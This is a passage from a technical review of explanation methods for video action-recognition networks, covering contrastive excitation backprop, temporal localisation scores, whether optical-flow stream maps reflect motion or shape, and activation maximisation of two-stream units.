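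Both regions that cEB-R highlighted, the hoop and the waves, are part of the setting. The hoop does not move, and a photograph of waves is enough to suggest surfing. This is consistent with the network's training, which partly used still photographs, and with the fact that its LSTM did not improve accuracy. Two chosen frames are not enough to show how often the setting, rather than the person's movement, distinguishes one action from another.

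### Finding the action in time

To find when an action happens, Bargal and colleagues sum the values in each frame's map. They first tested this on clips made by joining each of the 3,783 UCF101 test videos to a random video of another class.

The simplest clips are 16 frames long, and the action changes halfway through. Averaged over the test set, the cEB-R sums were positive during the target action and negative during the other one, and they changed sign close to the midpoint. Some change of sign was inevitable because the sums over a clip add up to zero, so the meaningful results are the timing of the change and the positive sums during the target action.

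Longer clips had 128 frames, with the target action at a random position between two stretches of the other video. Every method was given the action to look for. When the action's length was also given, each method chose the window of that length with the highest total. Otherwise, cEB-R started from the frame with the highest sum and extended the window in both directions until it reached a frame with a negative sum. EB-R could not be used in this second test because it has no negative values. The third method used the network's probability for the class at each frame, replacing it with 1 if it was at least 0.5 and with −1 if it was lower.

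A detection counted as correct if the chosen window and the true one overlapped for at least half of the total span they covered together. The scores are mean average precision, in per cent.

| Length of action | Known in advance? | Thresholded probability | EB-R | cEB-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 frames | Yes | 8.5 | 11.3 | 15.5 |
| 41 frames | Yes | 28.2 | 38.5 | 53.2 |
| 65 frames | Yes | 47.7 | 56.3 | 73.5 |
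| 11 frames | No | 3.4 | – | 4.1 |
| 41 frames | No | 9.5 | – | 47.9 |
| 65 frames | No | 35.7 | – | 62.0 |

The contrastive map came first at every length, and for a 65-frame action it beat the non-contrastive map by 17 points. But long actions are much easier to find by luck. In a 128-frame clip, a 65-frame window placed at random overlaps the true one enough to count as correct about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for 41 frames and 6 per cent for 11. The mean average precision of random windows would be lower than these rates, because it also depends on ranking. Even so, the 73.5 per cent for 65 frames is less impressive than it looks, and the 53.2 per cent for 41 frames is perhaps better evidence for cEB-R.

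The thresholded probability is a weak baseline because it replaces both 0.49 and 0.01 with −1, discarding most of the information in the network's output. The splices also make the task unusually easy for a network that recognises settings. When skiing cuts to table tennis, the snow disappears with the skier, so a map can find the boundary without responding to movement.

THUMOS'14 provides a more realistic test, with 213 annotated videos that are not trimmed to the action. Bargal and colleagues cut them into 128-frame clips and applied the pointing game over time, counting a hit when the frame with the highest value fell within the action.

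| Method | Hits, per cent |
|---|---|
| Random frame | 57.3 |
| Frame with the highest class probability | 65.8 |
| Frame with the highest cEB-R sum | 65.1 |
| Highest probability and cEB-R combined | 77.4 |

Here the probability did as well as the contrastive map, without any backward pass. It was no longer thresholded, which may explain part of its recovery. Both methods scored only about eight points above a random frame, but a random frame does well because the actions fill much of the clips. Unlike the probability, cEB-R also shows where in the frame the evidence is.

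The combined score suggests that the two methods make different mistakes, but the main text of the paper does not describe how the methods were combined. If a hit by either method counted, some of the gain would come from having two guesses. This test also has no EB-R score, so the evidence that contrast improves timing comes entirely from the spliced clips.

Bargal and colleagues also used cEB-R to mark the start and end of each action in THUMOS'14, with a mean average precision of 57.9 per cent. The systems they list for comparison, which were trained on annotated start and end times, ranged from 4.6 to 61.1 per cent. But cEB-R was given the name of the action to locate, while a normal detection system must also identify the action. The test also required an overlap of only 0.1, so marking a fragment of the action was often enough to count as correct.

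The same method can locate the evidence in a video for a word in its caption. For the caption "A man is talking about a phone", the cEB-R map for "man" highlighted the man only in frames where one appeared, and the map for "phone" did the same for the phone. Accuracy was measured only on still photographs. For phrases in the Flickr30k Entities captions, the map's highest point fell in the correct box 51.2 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than the centre of the picture did (49.2 per cent).

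### Why the frames compete

The advantage in timing and its main drawback both follow from the normalisation. Let pₜ be the share of the class's probability that reaches frame t, and qₜ the share of the dual unit's probability. Each set of shares adds up to one over the clip, so

Σₜ (pₜ − qₜ) = 1 − 1 = 0

EB largely preserves the total as it passes down through VGG16, so the sums of the heat maps also add up to about zero. One frame's sum can therefore be positive only if another's is negative.

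Suppose a clip has four frames and shows the action in the first two. An LSTM may give the later frames more weight just because it processed them more recently, and this affects each frame's share of both the contrastive and non-contrastive maps.

| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share for the class (p) | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Share for "not this class" (q) | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 1 |
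| Difference | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |

A search for the best two-frame window wrongly selects frames 3 and 4 when it uses the non-contrastive shares, but correctly selects frames 1 and 2 when it uses the difference. The subtraction removes the preference for late frames and also provides a natural cut-off at zero. This could explain why cEB-R did better than EB-R even when both were given the length of the action, although Bargal and colleagues did not test this explanation.

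Suppose that the clip shows the action from beginning to end. The class's shares might be 0.20, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.20, with 0.25 in every frame for "not this class". The differences are −0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and −0.05, so the window covers only frames 2 and 3 and cuts off half of the action. Some frames will always be cut off unless p and q are equal in every frame, in which case every sum is zero and the map gives no information about timing. For the same reason, a clip that never shows the action will usually have some positive frames.

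The sign of a frame's sum is therefore relative to the rest of the clip. The sum is positive when the frame's share of the clip's support for the class is larger than its share of the opposition, so adding or removing other frames can change the sign. EB-R's shares also depend on the other frames, since they add up to one, but they can all be positive. cEB-R's sums can all be positive only if the dual unit's map is empty for that clip.

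This matters for real videos because 128 frames last only four or five seconds at ordinary frame rates. Even when a longer action fills a whole clip, the window rule leaves part of it out. The detection test requires an overlap of only 0.1, so its results don't show most of this error.

Missing stretches also appear in *A Deep Action Segmentation and Its Explanation* (Trigkakis, 2017), a thesis on American football videos. Its network also takes colour frames, but combines them with filters that slide along the time axis instead of an LSTM. Trigkakis chose this design partly because the original form of EB does not apply directly to recurrent networks. The non-contrastive maps mixed signals from several classes in the same frame. The contrastive maps separated the classes better but were unavailable for parts of some sequences, in both the 16-frame and 64-frame models. These gaps fit the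 zero-sum rule, since frames with negative sums would look blank in a map that shows only positive values, but Trigkakis does not offer this explanation and reports no measurements of the maps.

Other methods do not require the values to sum to zero. *Play Fair* (Price and Damen, 2020) divides the class score among the frames using the Shapley value, a game-theory rule for sharing a reward among players. Each frame's value is the average change in the score when that frame joins a selection of the others. These values add up to the score, so every frame can have a positive value when the whole clip shows the action. The exact calculation requires a great many combinations of frames, but the paper gives an approximation whose computation grows only in proportion to the clip's length. *Interpreting Video Features* (Manttari, 2020) takes a more direct approach, disturbing the clip over time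 to find the moments that matter most to the prediction.

### What the rule predicts for a flow stream

No published study appears to have compared contrastive and non-contrastive EB maps on a flow stream. The software index Ecosyste.ms lists code for Will Price's undergraduate thesis, which analyses two-stream networks with EB, but the entry includes no results. The following is a prediction from the rule.

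A contrastive map of a flow stream should suppress movements that many actions share and keep those that are typical of one class. This requires the stream to have learned both shared and class-specific features, and Feichtenhofer (2018) found that two-stream networks learn both. In the archery flow images that Simonyan and Zisserman show, a moving hand and a bow both stand out. Many actions involve a moving hand, but few involve a bow. Suppose the map for "archery" gives the hand 0.7 and the bow 0.3, while the map for "not archery" gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Subtracting the second map from the first gives −0.2 at the hand and 0.2 at the bow, so the peak moves from the hand to the bow.

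The two examples from the colour network should then give different results on optical flow. Waves move, so a contrastive flow map could still mark them for "surfing". With a still camera, a basketball hoop has almost no flow until the ball or the player touches it, so the map for a dunk should highlight something that moves, such as the ball or the leaping player. The 22-point gap in the pointing game should also shrink, because the person produces most of the flow. When the camera pans, the contrastive peak could fall on the background instead.

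The prediction could fail when two actions use the same part of the body, as "hammering" and "brushing teeth" do. Suppose features for heavy strokes support "hammering", features for light strokes oppose it, and each kind sends 0.8 of its probability to the hand. The map adds up all the features at each location, so the difference at the hand is 0. The contrastive map would peak somewhere else, even though the hand's movement separated the two classes. The prediction could also fail if the shared movements have no negative weights to the class, because the subtraction would then leave them in the map.

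The original design also makes it hard to locate an action in time, because it scores each stack of ten flow fields separately. If a researcher computes a contrastive map for each stack, every map adds up to zero before clipping, so the sums that Bargal and colleagues used to find an action are zero at every moment. To compare moments, the researcher would have to normalise over all the stacks together. A higher sum for one stack would then mean lower sums for others, as happens with frames in cEB-R.

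## Whether a flow-stream map shows motion

A bright region in a flow-stream map is not enough to show that the network used motion there, because optical flow contains the shapes of moving things as well as their speed and direction. *Paying More Attention to Motion* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) shows Grad-CAM maps for a person playing the flute. The colour stream's map covers the player's body and part of the flute, while the flow stream's map covers the moving fingers. Concluding that the flow stream recognised the action from the fingers' movement alone assumes that the network did not use their shape, which the flow also contains.

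### Outlines in a flow field

If a hand moves three pixels to the right, one row of horizontal flow across it might be: 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 0, 0. A filter that subtracts each value from its right-hand neighbour outputs 3 at the left edge of the hand, −3 at the right edge and 0 everywhere else. The ReLU then changes the −3 to 0. A second filter with the opposite signs gives 3 at the right edge, so the two together output 3 at both edges. They do the same if the hand moves left. A later layer that adds their outputs could recognise the hand from its outline without any information about which way it moved.

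Another filter might respond to the threes themselves, and so to rightward movement. Either kind of filter would put the map's peak on the hand. A coarse map from a deep layer cannot even separate the edge of a small hand from its interior.

Outlines are useful for recognising actions. *On the Integration of Optical Flow and Action Recognition* (Sevilla-Lara, Jampani and colleagues, 2017) cites an earlier finding by Jhuang and colleagues that the flow around a person's contour seems to matter as much as the flow inside it. Body shape can be informative even when nothing moves. *Probing Identity-Specific Motion Signatures* (2026) tests whether networks can tell basketball players apart by their movements, using inputs that include silhouettes and skeletons. A single static pose gave the networks some information about the player's identity, although continuous video was the stronger cue.

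Movement without an outline can also be enough to recognise an action. Sevilla-Lara and colleagues point to Johansson's 1973 experiments, in which people recognised a range of actions from 10 to 12 moving dots on a person's joints. The flow stream could therefore use either outlines or movement, which can be tested by removing one of them.

### Shuffling the flow

Sevilla-Lara and colleagues tested this on UCF101 with a temporal segment network, whose flow stream takes blocks of five flow fields computed from six frames. They changed only the test videos, not the trained network. In one test they shuffled the five flow fields in each block. In another they shuffled the six frames first, then computed the flow between frames that were no longer neighbours in time. They also altered the colours, either by converting each video to grey and recolouring it with a random colour map or, more mildly,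 by rescaling the red, green and blue channels. The accuracies, in per cent, were as follows.

| Change to the test videos | Flow stream | Appearance stream |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.85 | 85.43 |
| Flow fields in random order | 78.64 | – |
| Frames in random order before computing flow | 59.55 | – |
| Random colour map | 84.30 | 34.23 |
| Rescaled colour channels | 85.71 | 62.65 |

The appearance stream takes one frame at a time, so shuffling does not apply to it.

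Shuffling the flow fields lowered accuracy by only eight points, which Sevilla-Lara and colleagues take as a sign that coherent trajectories are not the most important feature. But shuffling can leave much of the motion intact. The five fields cover a fraction of a second, and if a hand moves steadily during that time, its flow might be 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, which is the same in any order. Even when the movement varies, each field still contains the true speed and direction at its own moment. The test shows that the order of the fields matters little, but the network could still have relied heavily on the movement within each one.

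Shuffling the frames is a harsher test. If the hand is at positions 0, 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 in the six frames, and shuffling changes the order to 6, 0, 12, 3, 15, 9, the displacements become −6, 12, −9, 12 and −6 instead of 3 each time. The speeds and directions are wrong, but each flow field still contains a patch around the hand. The flow stream classified 59.55 per cent of the videos correctly from such input, compared with about 1 per cent for guessing. Sevilla-Lara and colleagues conclude that much of the value of flow does not come from motion as such.

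That conclusion fits the 59.55 per cent, but the flow stream's accuracy also fell by 27 points in the test, so true motion clearly mattered. Some of the loss may come from unfamiliar input, since the network had never seen scrambled flow in training. But the loss also leaves out part of motion's contribution, because scrambled flow still shows which parts of the picture moved and roughly how much. A fast hand, for example, ends up further from its earlier positions than a slow one. The remaining accuracy is therefore not all due to shape.

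The colour tests support Sevilla-Lara and colleagues' explanation that flow is useful because it hardly changes with appearance. If two people perform the same action in different clothes, their colour frames differ but their flow is nearly the same, so the flow network needs fewer examples to learn the action. This would also help explain why the appearance stream overtakes the flow stream on Kinetics. A larger training set contains a wider range of clothes, backgrounds and lighting, so the colour network can learn to ignore them.

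### More accurate flow and flow trained for recognition

If the flow stream depended on precise motion, more accurate flow should give better recognition. Sevilla-Lara and colleagues compared six flow algorithms, fine-tuning a version of the flow stream on each one's output. They measured accuracy by end-point error, the average distance between estimated and true flow vectors. UCF101 has no ground-truth flow, so they used errors from two other datasets, one made from an animated film.

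A flow algorithm's overall error was a poor guide to recognition accuracy. LDOF had a relatively large error but gave the best recognition accuracy. Flow accuracy on particular kinds of pixel was more closely linked to recognition, with a correlation of 0.89 for displacements below 10 pixels and 0.72 for pixels within 10 pixels of a motion boundary. The boundary result fits the idea that the network uses outlines, but it is weak evidence because, with six algorithms, a correlation as strong as 0.72 arises by chance about one time in ten. If anything, the small-displacement result suggests that the network uses motion, because actions such as knitting and applying eye make-up consist of small movements.

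Sevilla-Lara and colleagues then trained two flow-estimation networks, FlowNet and SpyNet, to reduce classification errors. They connected them to the recognition network, which they kept fixed. Recognition accuracy rose from 56.86 to 59.41 per cent with FlowNet and from 80.91 to 81.47 per cent with SpyNet. The flow did not become more accurate by the usual measure, end-point error. On the animated film, FlowNet's error rose slightly, from 8.55 to 8.65, and SpyNet's stayed at about 10.72.

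To see where the flow had changed, they used another network to find the people in each frame and measured the average change per pixel.

| Flow network | On people | Elsewhere | Near a person's edge | Away from the edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyNet | 0.118 | 0.017 | 0.105 | 0.019 |
| FlowNet | 0.505 | 0.072 | 0.468 | 0.082 |

The flow changed about seven times as much on people as elsewhere, and nearly six times as much near their edges as away from them. It changed, for example, on the fingers of a typing hand and the arm of an archer. These places matter for recognition, but the measurement does not separate shape from movement, because half of the band around the edge lies inside the person and people also move the most in these videos. Likewise, a map that peaks on a person's arm could reflect either the arm's shape or its movement.

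### What flow adds to colour

The gain in accuracy from adding a flow stream does not show that the added information is motion. The gain appears in every comparison of the two streams given earlier, and Zhu and colleagues describe the information in flow as "orthogonal" to that in a colour image. But a flow stream that used only outlines would make different mistakes from a colour stream confused by clothing and backgrounds, so averaging the two would still help.

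Results on Something-Something V2 strengthen the reply, because many of the dataset's classes look alike in any single frame. *Attention Distillation for Learning Video Representations* (2020), a revised version of Liu and colleagues' study, reports 47.3 per cent accuracy on this dataset for a colour I3D network, 46.7 for a flow network and 53.7 for the two together. It is hard to attribute a gain of more than six points to clearer outlines alone.

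Playing the test videos backwards gives more direct evidence, because it reverses the motion without changing any shapes. Liu and colleagues trained I3D networks on normal videos and tested them on reversed ones.

| Network | UCF101, normal | UCF101, reversed | HMDB51, normal | HMDB51, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 94.8 | 94.7 | 70.9 | 70.2 |
| Flow | 94.0 | 89.9 | 73.9 | 66.0 |

The flow network lost 4.1 and 7.9 points, while the colour network lost less than one point on each dataset. So the flow network uses the direction or order of movement, at least for some clips. It still classified 89.9 per cent of the reversed UCF101 clips correctly, but it may still have used movement in those clips, because many actions, such as brushing teeth, look much the same in reverse.

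Videos with no shape in them would help test whether a flow-stream map shows motion. *Is Appearance Free Action Recognition Possible?* (Ilic, 2022) introduces a dataset in which each frame looks like noise and the action appears only when the frames play in sequence. People recognised actions in these videos almost as well as in ordinary ones, and far better than the 11 networks in the study did. In the more recent *Appearance-free Action Recognition*, 22 people trained on natural videos of five actions and were then tested on noise and moving-dot versions they had not practised on. The paper's model of their behaviour has a flow pathway that groups points moving together.

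These dot videos show the value of a motion input, but the flow stream still receives shape information from them. When a hand-shaped group of dots moves three pixels to the right, no single frame shows the hand's outline, but an accurate flow algorithm recovers a hand-shaped patch of horizontal flow values equal to three, just as it would from an ordinary video of the same movement.

### Removing motion from a clip

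The problem is even harder in a single network that takes a block of colour frames, because appearance and movement enter through the same input. In *Discriminating Spatial and Temporal Relevance in Deep Taylor Decompositions*, Hiley, Taylor and colleagues (2019) tried to separate the two by comparing each clip with frozen versions of itself. Their network, C3D, uses 3D filters on 16-frame inputs and reached 75 per cent accuracy on UCF101. They made the maps with deep Taylor decomposition, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation that carries the class score back to the pixels as "relevance".

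The method has four steps:

1. Compute the map R for the original 16-frame clip.
2. Take one frame and repeat it 16 times, which makes a clip with the same appearance and no motion.
3. Compute the map for the same class on this frozen clip, and call the result for that frame S.
4. Repeat for every frame, and subtract: motion relevance = R − S.

Suppose that, for a clip of pull-ups, the original map has values of 4 at the bar and 6 at the man, and the frozen map has values of 5 at the bar and 4 at the man. Subtracting the frozen map from the original leaves −1 at the bar and 2 at the man. This resembles the contrastive maps described above, but the contrast is with a motionless version of the clip rather than with other classes.

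In Hiley and colleagues' pull-up example, the original map marked most of the scene, especially edges. After the subtraction, positive relevance remained on the man's head and torso, while relevance on the metal frame, the background and a watermark became negative. The positive relevance was concentrated at the top and bottom of the pull-up, where the movement changes direction. In a tennis serve, positive relevance remained on the ball and the player's upper body.

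These are only two examples, though the paper says that other clips gave similar results. Another problem is that the frozen maps show the evidence for "pull-ups" in clips that the network assigned to other classes. The network classified four frozen frames from the pull-up video as wall push-ups, golf swing, and clean and jerk (twice). Hiley and colleagues acknowledge that the method is an approximation and that the two parts do not add up to the original relevance.

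Subtraction also cannot divide evidence that depends on shape and movement together. If a unit responds only to an arm-shaped outline moving upwards, it does not respond to the frozen clip, so S is 0 at the arm and all the relevance there counts as motion. But the unit would also not respond to a different shape moving upwards. A positive value in the final map shows that the evidence changed when the movement stopped, but the shape may have been just as necessary.

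### Keeping relevance that changes over time

In 2020, Hiley and several of the same co-authors proposed a different method, selective relevance, in *Explaining Motion Relevance for Activity Recognition in Video Deep Learning Models*. They objected that their earlier one used frozen clips unlike anything the network had seen in training, that its negative values showed it had not separated appearance from motion accurately, and that its computation grew with the number of frames. Selective relevance needs only the original map. It measures how quickly the relevance at each location changes from frame to frame, using a Sobel filter (a standard edge detector, here applied along the time axis). It then keeps the original relevance only where the change is above a threshold:

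keep R(t, x, y) if G(t, x, y) > nσ, and set it to 0 otherwise

Here G is the rate of change over time, σ is the standard deviation and n is a number the user chooses. If the relevance at a tree is 2 in every frame, its rate of change is 0 and the tree disappears from the map, but a location where relevance rises from 0 to 2 as a racket arrives stays. The filter works on the map because filtering the video would keep every moving object, including those the network ignored. In a clip of a jet ski, the filter kept the jet ski and removed the surf and buoys, which were also moving.

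The test of the method used 1,010 UCF101 videos with n = 4, and again used C3D. Precision is the percentage of marked locations that also have optical flow.

| Type of map | Precision, original | Precision, selective | Share of relevance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Taylor | 27.8 | 41.1 | 10.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 28.2 | 36.1 | 2.6 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 42.9 | 45.8 | 36.9 |

Selective relevance raised precision for all three types of map and added only about a millisecond of computation. Still, more than half of the locations it kept had no optical flow. Precision is also a limited test, because camera movement produces flow almost everywhere and so raises any map's precision.

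The paper treats the last column as a measure of the network's bias, and concludes from the deep Taylor and Grad-CAM rows that around 90 per cent of the relevance in the maps was stable over time, and so probably context. But the threshold largely determines this figure. If the average change is near zero, no more than about one location in 16 can be four standard deviations above the average, whatever the network has learned. A map that marks most of the scene is therefore almost certain to keep only a small share. Guided Grad-CAM, which marks far fewer locations, kept 36.9 per cent. The paper recommends tuning the threshold for each task.

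Relevance that stays constant over time can still come from motion. C3D's last layer has only two time steps for 16 frames, so a Grad-CAM map can hardly change within a clip, and in many cases selective relevance, which filters out constant relevance, left most frames blank. A hand scrubbing back and forth within one cell of a coarse map could also produce constant relevance, and the filter would discard it even if the network recognised the action by the scrubbing. The precision scores and the examples show that the method removes background clutter, but they are much weaker evidence about how much of the decision depends on motion.

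### Teaching a colour network where the flow network looks

Attention distillation approaches the question from the other side, by testing how much a colour network gains from a flow network's map. Liu and colleagues first trained a flow version of I3D with learned attention whose weights add up to one at each time step. They then trained a colour version with two attention maps. One, the appearance map, was free to find whatever helped recognition, apart from a mild push towards uniform weights. The other, the motion map, had to imitate the flow network's map. The penalty for a mismatch was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

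penalty = Σₜ Σₓ A(t, x) log [A(t, x) / Ã(t, x)]

where A is the colour network's motion map, Ã is the flow network's map, t is the time step and x is the location. After training, the colour network needs no optical flow.

The 2019 version of the paper claims improvements of more than 1 per cent on UCF101, HMDB51 and Something-Something V2, but its results show gains of 0.9, 1.1 and 1.8 points respectively. The 2020 version gives the improvement as "∼1%". On UCF101 and HMDB51, the comparison also mixes two changes, because the baseline has no attention. Combining the accuracies from both versions separates the effects of the two changes.

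| Test set | Colour only | With learned attention | With imitated flow map |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101, first split | 94.8 | 95.1 | 95.7 |
| HMDB51, first split | 70.9 | 71.3 | 72.0 |
| Something-Something V2 | 47.3 | 48.1 | 49.9 |
| EGTEA Gaze+ | 47.3 | 49.1 | 49.5 |

Imitating the flow map adds 0.6, 0.7 and 1.8 points over attention alone on the first three datasets, but only 0.4 points on EGTEA Gaze+, a set of videos filmed from the wearer's viewpoint. The flow network was a poor teacher there, with 40.4 per cent accuracy, because the wearer's head moves constantly.

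The gains suggest that the flow network's map contains useful location information. In a separate test that supports this, Liu and colleagues used a pixel-level F1 score to compare the maps with boxes around the action in a subset of UCF101. Learned attention scored 36.9 in a colour network and 44.0 in a flow network. The imitated map scored 46.0, although it came from colour frames.

The gains cannot show what the flow network detected at those locations. Suppose the flow map gives the hand a weight of 0.8 and the face 0.2. One flow network might produce these weights because it detects an up-and-down movement, and another because it detects the outline of a hand. The penalty would be the same in both cases, so it would train the colour network in the same way.

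Tests on reversed videos suggest that the distilled network picked up little of the flow network's sensitivity to movement. It lost 0.6 points on UCF101 and 1.4 on HMDB51 when the videos ran backwards, and these losses were much closer to the plain colour network's than to the flow network's. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that learning to identify moving regions is not necessarily the right way to encode motion.

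They checked whether their network merely copied the locations. They trained a colour network that received the flow network's actual map, both in training and in testing, and it reached 95.1 per cent on UCF101 and 71.6 on HMDB51. The network that predicted the map itself did slightly better, at 95.7 and 72.0, which they take as evidence that it had learned features related to motion. That is plausible, but the differences are small, and an extra task during training can improve a network's features in other ways. On UCF101, using the actual flow map gave no higher accuracy than ordinary learned attention.

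A good deal of what the flow network has learned is missing from its map. When the 2020 version averaged the distilled network's predictions with those of a flow network, accuracy on Something-Something V2 rose from 49.9 to 54.6 per cent. If the map had transferred everything useful in the flow stream, adding the flow network's predictions would have helped much less.

Researchers still train models to imitate attention maps. *MotionEnhancer* (2026) trains video question-answering models to match a video generator's attention maps. It first selects the parts of the generator's attention that are most sensitive to motion, rather than treating all of it as related to motion.

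### Separate masks for appearance and time

In *Disentangling Where and When*, Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026) return to the problem Hiley and colleagues raised, by changing the clip and checking the prediction. They search simultaneously for two small masks that preserve the original prediction. The appearance mask selects pixels to keep sharp and blurs the rest. The motion mask selects frames to keep and replaces every other frame with a copy of the nearest kept one. If the mask keeps frames 3 and 6 of eight, the network receives frames 3, 3, 3, 3, 6, 6, 6, 6.

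They tested networks that take colour frames as input. On two sets of kitchen videos, the networks predict a verb and a noun separately, such as "put down" and "plate". The noun guides the appearance mask and the verb guides the motion mask. With a network called TSM on EPIC-Kitchens, the masks kept 10.3 per cent of the pixels and 24.5 per cent of the frames. Removing the selected frames changed the predicted verb in 62 per cent of clips, compared with 20 and 21 per cent for frames selected by two older methods.

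The result was weaker on Something-Something V2, where the classes do not split into verbs and nouns. Removing the selected frames changed TSM's prediction in 62 per cent of clips, compared with 61 per cent for one of the older methods. With another network, TimeSformer, both older methods did better than the new one. Keeping only the selected frames preserved TSM's prediction in just 13 per cent of clips, so they were rarely enough on a dataset where the course of the movement defines the action.

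For these clips, Vasu and colleagues also pushed the motion mask towards frames with a lot of optical flow. The finished masks still correlated at only 0.37 with the amount of flow. Evidently, the frames that matter most to a network are not just those with the most motion.

The motion mask is a mask over time. Replacing a frame removes its movement and anything visible only in that frame. In a clip of someone pouring water, the mask kept two frames in which a hand operates the tap. The network may have used the hand's movement between them or simply the sight of a hand on a tap. Vasu and colleagues also found that the two masks are not fully independent. The noun signal affected the motion mask about as strongly as the verb signal did, and the appearance mask had a similar problem.

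The method is more informative when the mask is nearly empty. For the verb "wash" in EGTEA Gaze+, the mask kept an average of 0.8 frames out of eight, while the network remained about 90 per cent confident. A network that can recognise washing from almost no change between frames probably relies on a sink or a tap. Vasu and colleagues rightly present this as a suspicion to test by changing the videos.

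*Disentangled Concepts Speak Louder Than Words* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) avoids the ambiguity by building the separation into the network. The network predicts an action from three kinds of named evidence: objects, scenes and sequences of human poses. A user can see how much the pose sequences contributed. However, the method requires retraining, so the explanation applies to the new network and not to an existing flow stream. A pose sequence also contains the body's shape at each moment, not just its movement.

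### Motion in video generators

The same difficulty arises in research on video generators. *Motion Attribution for Video Generation* (Wu, Paschalidou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding which training clips most influence how things move in generated videos. The method compares the gradient from a training clip with the gradient from an example of the desired motion, such as rolling or floating. To focus on motion, it multiplies the error at each location by the amount of optical flow there before computing the gradients.

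A generator trained further on the 10 per cent of clips with the highest influence scored 47.6 on a standard measure of how much movement the generated videos contain, compared with 43.8 when the clips were chosen without the flow weighting and 41.3 when they were chosen at random. Choosing the clips with the most movement gave only 40.1. The most influential tenth of the clips had barely more movement on average than the least influential tenth (3.85 against 3.69).

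The amount of flow is therefore a poor proxy for influence, much as it was for Vasu and colleagues. Weighting by flow helps to find clips from which a model learns motion, but it does not isolate motion completely. If a generated hand moves correctly but has the wrong colour, the error falls in a region with high flow and receives a high weight. Wu and colleagues also note that the weighting can overemphasise clips in which only the camera moves.

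Some attention inside a video generator links places in different frames, so it can be checked directly against movement. *Controlling Motion Transfer in Diffusion Transformers via Attention Heads* (2026) turns these links into displacement maps, which give a direction and a distance for each location. The maps from some attention heads (separate sets of attention weights within a layer) followed the movement of objects and backgrounds more accurately than others. An ordinary flow-stream map cannot be tested this way, because it does not record the direction of movement.

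## Where the evidence lies and what was learned

An attention map adds up all the features at each place, so it gives a location but doesn't show which features the network used there. If a fused network's map for "apply lipstick" peaks around the eyes, the network may have used their shape, their movement or the colour of the skin.

A map also covers only one clip. In *What have we learned from deep representations for action recognition?*, Feichtenhofer, Pinz, Wildes and Zisserman avoid real clips altogether because any particular set of samples would bias the picture of what a network has learned. In a longer version of the study, from 2020, they object that methods starting from a given input show only how the network responds to that input. This weakens any conclusion about what a network has learned that rests on a handful of maps. For example, if a unit responds to moving eyes, maps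 of clips where the eyes are still will not show it. A map can still be used to explain a single prediction, since the clip is what matters there.

### Building an input that excites a unit

Their alternative is activation maximisation, which starts from noise in both the colour and the flow input. A forward pass computes the activation of one chosen channel, summed over all locations, and a backward pass computes the gradient of that sum with respect to every input value. The method adds a small multiple of this gradient to the input and repeats these steps until the input settles, without changing the network's weights. A gradient map uses the same kind of gradient but computes it only once and leaves the clip unchanged.

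Without restrictions, the result can look like no video at all. Feichtenhofer and his co-authors therefore search for the input V that maximises

a(V) / (ρ²â) − λR(V)

Here a(V) is the summed activation of the channel, â is its highest activation on a set of held-out videos, and ρ is the width of the input area that a unit in that layer depends on. Dividing by ρ²â puts different units on a similar scale. R is a penalty for unnatural inputs and λ is its weight.

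The penalty has two parts. The energy part grows with the size of the input values and forbids any above a fixed limit, so that a few extreme pixels cannot dominate. The smoothness part is

Σ [κ(Δₕ² + Δᵥ²) + χΔₜ²]

where Δₕ, Δᵥ and Δₜ are the differences between neighbouring values horizontally, vertically and in time. The weight κ controls smoothness within a frame, and χ controls how fast the motion may vary.

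Suppose the horizontal flow at one pixel is 2, 2, 2, 2 over four time steps. Its differences in time are all zero, so χ has no effect. If the flow is 2, −2, 2, −2 instead, the differences are −4, 4 and −4, and their squares add up to 48. This back-and-forth movement has a temporal penalty of 480 with χ = 10 and none with χ = 0. The energy penalty is the same for both sequences. Searching with a high χ therefore finds the steady motion that best excites a unit, while χ = 0 also allows rapid changes. The study fixes κ at 1 and compares χ values of 10, 5, 1 and 0.

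### What the units respond to

Most of the results come from a fused two-stream network trained on UCF101, in which the two streams first meet at the last convolutional layer. One unit in that layer responds strongly to billiards clips. Its preferred colour input contains several coloured blobs, and its preferred flow input contains discs moving in straight lines. When χ is 0, the flow pattern instead accelerates in several directions, as when the white ball strikes the others.

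The colour input changes too, even though its penalty stays the same. Feichtenhofer and colleagues take this as evidence that the unit responds to a particular appearance paired with a particular motion. That is plausible for a unit that combines both inputs, but runs that start from different noise can also produce different results. Repeating the search several times with the same χ would show how much of the change comes from the penalty.

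A second unit seems to belong to "playing tabla", a class of drumming videos. With strong smoothing, it responds most to a skin-coloured patch that moves sideways, which could be the drummer's head. With χ = 0, it responds most to a drum with hand-like shapes above it and a rapid oscillation where the hands would strike.

Other units serve several classes. Two seem useful for both yo-yo and nunchucks, and others for ball sports such as football and table tennis. The longer version of the study also records each unit's strongest response to the test videos. Most units in the fusion layer respond to classes that look and move alike, but many also respond strongly to a broad range of other classes.

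The flow stream also tolerates differences in speed. One unit in a middle layer responds most strongly to patches that move upwards. The best speed changes with χ but the direction does not, and all of these inputs excite the unit strongly. Such a unit would help to recognise running at any pace, but because it responds across speeds, a map can look the same for a slow runner and a fast one.

Some early flow filters compare the motion at neighbouring places. One responds most strongly to horizontal motion around its edge and accelerating vertical motion in its centre. A filter like this uses the boundary of a moving region together with its direction of movement. Sevilla-Lara and colleagues shuffled frames to test whether the network uses outlines or motion, but the network may not fully separate the two.

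Some of the shapes the flow stream responds to most strongly may come from earlier training on photographs. In a two-stream network trained on Kinetics, the colour and flow filters had similar spatial patterns, although the streams were not connected during training. The longer version of the paper attributes this to their similar starting weights, which came from training on ImageNet photographs.

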